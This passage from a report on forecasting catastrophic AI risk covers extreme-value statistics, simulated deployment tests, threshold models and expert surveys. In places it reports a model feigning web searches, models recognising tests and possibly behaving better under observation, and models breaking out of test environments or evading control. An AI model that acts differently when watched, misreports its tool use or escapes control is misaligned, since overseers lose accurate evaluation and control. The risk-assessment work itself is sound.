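Clustering also biases the formula's forecasts, because the formula leaves out the extremal index. Risky queries probably cluster in real use, since people share tricks that work. If they do, the formula overstates the chance of at least one harmful answer and understates how many harmful answers arrive together.

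### Whether test queries resemble real ones

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. The two can differ because attackers adapt to a model and ordinary users find new uses for it. When Schwarzer and Niekum created a mismatch by drawing the password game's test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled.

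Using real conversations reduces the problem. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, replaced the last reply with one from a new model, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they measured the same behaviours in actual use. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was in how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

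The largest errors came mainly from mismatches between the simulated and real software, such as differences in the tools available to the model. With a perfect match, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the models in the study were closely related, and assuming that each rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation was more useful for behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half.

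Realistic conversations also make it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional safety and ability tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a forecast from conventional tests will be too low, even if the curve fits the test data well.

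Counting misbehaviour directly doesn't work for the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing one, while a billion real conversations would contain about a hundred. A forecast from elicitation probabilities could in principle detect such a failure, but only if less extreme conversations show signs of it.

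### From frequency of behaviour to severity of harm

All these studies estimate how often a model produces an output, but none measures what people do with it. A query with an elicitation probability of 50% produces harmful answers ten times as often as one with 5%, but the individual answers are no more harmful. The tail of elicitation probabilities therefore cannot be used to estimate α, the tail index of deaths or losses. Even the graded scale that Eshra and colleagues use measures how long or repetitive responses are, and long or repetitive responses usually waste only computing time.

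The forecasts can help with one part of the calculation in the first section:

expected catastrophes = queries × chance of a harmful answer × chance that a harmful answer leads to a catastrophe.

Suppose a model answers a billion queries a year and one answer in 10 million is dangerous, which makes about 100 dangerous answers a year. If one in 1,000 of these leads to more than 50 deaths, we should expect a catastrophe about once every ten years, but if only one in a million does, about once every 10,000 years. Forecasts of how often models give dangerous information were typically off by a factor of six, much less than the factor of 1,000 between these two cases. The chance that a dangerous answer leads to catastrophe depends on who receives it, whether they could have found it elsewhere, and what else they need to cause harm, and we can't learn any of this by running more queries.

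Tests of AI agents could come closer to measuring severity, because an agent acts directly. A simulated agent with control of a bank account could lose $100 or $1 million, and researchers could record the amount in each run. They could then fit a distribution to the block maxima of these losses, using as many blocks as they could simulate. The result would still describe only the simulated accounts, and no loss could exceed the amount the researchers had put in them.

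## Structural models and expert judgement for harms without precedent

Extrapolation assumes that the largest harms arise in the same way as smaller ones. This may be false for AI, and that possibility is the most serious objection to estimating catastrophic risk from incident records. Suppose that an AI system evades its developer's control and shuts down a country's power grid. A long record of self-driving crashes would contain no information about how likely this was, even if a GEV curve fitted the crashes perfectly. Max-stability justifies extrapolation only for a process that is already producing incidents. The dragon-kings in the nuclear record were a milder problem because they were reactor accidents like the others.

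According to Bales (2025), most people doubt that AI can currently cause an existential catastrophe, but such harm becomes more likely as AI grows more sophisticated and pervasive. If the doubters are right, every incident on record involves systems that couldn't have produced the event we want to forecast.

### Familiar and unfamiliar harms

The history of reactor safety only partly supports the usual reply that many disasters are larger versions of familiar failures. In 1975, the US nuclear regulator published WASH-1400, the first systematic study of the probability of reactor accidents. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, by the research group SaferAI, the study found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on. Events of this kind led to the Three Mile Island accident four years later. The individual failures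 were familiar, but the researchers found the danger by modelling how failures combine, and a curve fitted to the sizes of past accidents would not have revealed it.

Forecasters mostly expect familiar causes, at least near the legal threshold of 50 deaths. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel considered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The panel most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon came after these. The record is more informative about some of these harms than others:

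| Harm | Smaller versions so far | Use of past incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Transport accidents | Many crashes | Can inform the tail while designs stay similar |
| Cyberattacks and fraud | Many, with losses in money | Can inform the tail, but AI may change the number and size of attacks |
| Military targeting errors | A few contested cases | Relevant, but too few to fit |
| AI-assisted biological attack | Dangerous answers in tests | No tail of deaths to extend |
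| Loss of control | Models that broke out of test environments | Some evidence on frequency, almost none on severity |

Touzet and colleagues report another way to divide the hazards in this list. Some come from incompetence, as when a car fails to recognise a pedestrian, and others from competence, as when a model is very good at finding security flaws. Better AI should make the first kind rarer and the second more dangerous. A tail fitted to both kinds together could therefore stay the same for years while the risk shifts from the first kind to the second.

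### Jumps past a threshold

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models a change of mechanism mathematically. A quantity q, such as the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on a model's safeguards, varies at random. While q is below a critical value q*, the system stays in a safe state and the damage Y is zero. Above q*, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant one, causing damage that depends on the size of the jump. Perrier's theorem gives conditions under which, for large y,

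P(Y > y) = P(q ≥ q* + η(y)),

where η(y) is a margin that shrinks to zero as y grows. At high levels of damage, the tail probability is then almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold.

Taken literally, this implies infinite damage at every crossing, because otherwise the left side would fall to zero as y grows while the right side would not. The result makes more sense as an approximation for y up to the size of the jump. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a crossing in a given year, and every crossing kills at least a million people. The chance of more than 1,000 deaths from this mechanism is then 2%, the same as the chance of more than 100,000. The tail is flat over this range, and incidents from below the threshold give no evidence of this.

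The theorem requires the jump to grow without limit as q approaches q* from above. Perrier's main example, the "fold" from a branch of mathematics called catastrophe theory, doesn't meet this condition. In the fold, the new state is at a distance proportional to √(q − q*), which is close to zero just past the threshold. Large damage then requires q to be far above q*, so η(y) grows with y instead of shrinking. If damage is proportional to the square of the distance, it is proportional to q − q*, so its tail is exactly as heavy as the tail of q and the threshold itself doesn't create a heavy tail.

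To use the model, an analyst would need to know what q measures, where the threshold is, how q is distributed near it, and how much damage a jump of a given size causes. Perrier acknowledges that what q represents is still debated, and does not fit the model to data. Perrier suggests finding such quantities and keeping them well below their thresholds. If anyone could identify one, it would provide a warning before the first incident.

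### What ten years without a catastrophe rule out

For a catastrophe without precedent, the only incident data are the years in which it didn't happen. Suppose that such events occur at random at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in ten years is e^(−10λ), and the 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

λ = −log(0.05)/10 ≈ 0.30 a year.

A decade without a catastrophe is therefore compatible with a 26% chance of one next year. Lowering this upper limit to 1% a year would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

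If the risk is rising, the early years were safer than the present, so they provide less evidence about the current risk. The table shows the limits for three rates of growth, including 56% a year, the rate at which incident counts rose in the previous example of growing exposure.

| Growth in the yearly rate | Upper limit for next year's rate | Chance of at least one event next year at that limit |
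|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 26% |
| 56% a year | 1.7 | 82% |
| Doubling every year | 3.0 | 95% |

Some risks have no yearly rate. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) separates annual risks from those that come with a one-time event, such as the creation of a particular kind of AI system. If nobody has built that system yet, ten years without a disaster include no trials of it, so the upper limit that the incident record puts on the chance of disaster is still 100%.

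Even if the rate is constant, a decade without a catastrophe is only about 2.5 times as likely at a rate of 1% a year as at 10% a year.

### Models built from causal steps

Safety engineers estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened by breaking them into steps. Touzet and colleagues describe two standard ways to do this. An event tree starts from one event and follows its possible consequences, while a fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

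One event tree begins when a developer releases a model that can create very convincing phishing schemes. It then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether defences detect the attack, and whether the attackers reach critical infrastructure. With invented probabilities of 50%, 20% and 5% for the harmful branches, the chance of the worst outcome is 0.5%. But each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps. If organisations that miss the attack also tend to have poorly protected infrastructure, the last probability might be 50% instead of 5%, which would raise the chance of the worst outcome to 5%.

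The most detailed application to AI so far covers cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, each for one type of attacker, target and method. All have the same basic form:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The researchers first estimated each factor without AI, using past attacks and expert review. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve cybersecurity test problems of a given difficulty. Nine of the 43 experts approached gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their answers and estimated again. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000,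 so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used a language model to simulate the experts.

Estimated damage was higher with late-2025 AI than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts estimated a much larger increase than the simulated experts, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. SaferAI adds that nobody has yet checked the models against real incidents and that the models treat the factors as independent.

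A commenter on that account argues that it would be better to ask experts directly for the total damage, because they can consider that attacks might multiply once they prove profitable, or that defenders might invest more after heavy losses. A fixed product of factors leaves out these reactions. SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier and that explicit steps show where they disagree, but concedes that errors in combining the steps could cancel out this advantage. The commenter's point seems particularly strong for catastrophes, because the reactions of attackers and defenders can determine whether an attack stays small. For loss of control, SaferAI is pursuing a more qualitative approach.

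### What experts forecast

Direct forecasts don't need a model, but they depend heavily on which event is being forecast and on who answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 points among the five levels of MIT FutureTech's severity scale, the highest of which starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If current practices continued, the average probability of reaching that level by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for "dangerous capabilities", at 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%), and fell to 12% if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. The interval describes uncertainty in the average, so individual experts can differ by much more.

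We can't combine the 18 figures into one probability. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. The definition also includes harm that builds up over time. Unemployment or environmental damage could cost $100 billion over five years without any single incident that a block maximum would record.

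In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel about more specific events. The median forecast for an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 35% among the public. The forecasters must have excluded most of the contested cases in the incident databases. If the 737 MAX crashes and the Minab strike counted as two such events in ten years, and the rate stayed the same, another by 2050 would be about 99% likely.

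For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median expert gave much lower figures, which depended on how fast AI advances:

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

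The last row is the median forecast of four leading AI models in September 2026. Both it and the second row come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. These forecasts are closer together than those of human forecasters often are, but the models may share training data and therefore errors.

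Individual estimates of the risk vary widely. Faisal (2026), in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, reports that Nikola Jurkovic of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, puts the chance that humanity is destroyed or disempowered by the end of 2030 at about 50% without a deliberate slowdown. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12%. If each group's estimate implies a constant yearly risk, a decade without a catastrophe would shift the odds between the two views by only about 3% toward the sceptics.

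The average also depends on whether it is a median or a mean. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that different wordings produce substantially different results, and that optimists about the field may be overrepresented in the sample. More respondents would narrow the interval around the average but wouldn't remove these biases.

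### Adding judgement to a tail estimate

An estimated tail could improve a scenario model for familiar harms. Murray and colleagues model damage with a bounded distribution. Its mean is the sum of the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, all divided by six. If an expert's values for an attack on a large company are $0.1 million, $1 million and $10 million, the distribution has a mean of $2.35 million and gives no chance of a loss above $10 million. Touzet and colleagues warn that such bounds in another cyber risk framework can understate extreme losses.

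Suppose instead that past claims show that 1% of attacks cost more than $10 million, and that losses above that amount have a tail index α of 1.2. The mean loss rises by only 25%, to $2.9 million, but the chance that an attack costs more than $1 billion rises from zero to about 1 in 25,000. With 1,000 successful attacks a year, such a loss would occur about once every 25 years. Experts would still have to judge how AI changes the number of attackers, their chance of success and perhaps α.

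The same tail can't account for the panel's forecasts of much larger catastrophes. If we treat the 62% and 2% forecasts for 2050 as points on one power law for deaths, α is about 0.23, and an event 100 times larger is only about three times rarer. None of the longer disaster records has a tail nearly that heavy. With an α of 0.7, closer to the estimates for wars and cyber events, the 62% forecast would imply a chance of roughly 1 in 120,000 that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. The comparison is rough because the event forecast at 62% can also qualify through financial damage. Still, the experts appear to assume a separate mechanism for the largest catastrophes, as in the threshold model.

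An analyst could add the risk estimated from the incident record to the risk that experts assign to an unprecedented mechanism. The invented record of 40 quarters, with ξ = 1, gave about a 10% chance of an incident with more than 50 deaths in a decade. Suppose experts also judge that an unprecedented mechanism has a 1% chance of killing more than 5 million people in that decade.

| Deaths exceeded | Chance from familiar harms | Chance from the new mechanism |
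|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 1% |
| 500 | 1% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 million | 0.0001% | 1% |

Most of the estimated risk comes from the incident record below 500 deaths and from expert judgement above 500. This threshold moves to 5,000 deaths if the experts' estimate is 0.1%, and to 50 if it is 10%. Between those two estimates, the total chance of more than 50 deaths only rises from about 10% to 19%, while the chance of more than 5,000 rises from 0.2% to 10%. A longer and more accurate incident record would hardly narrow the range for more than 5,000 deaths.
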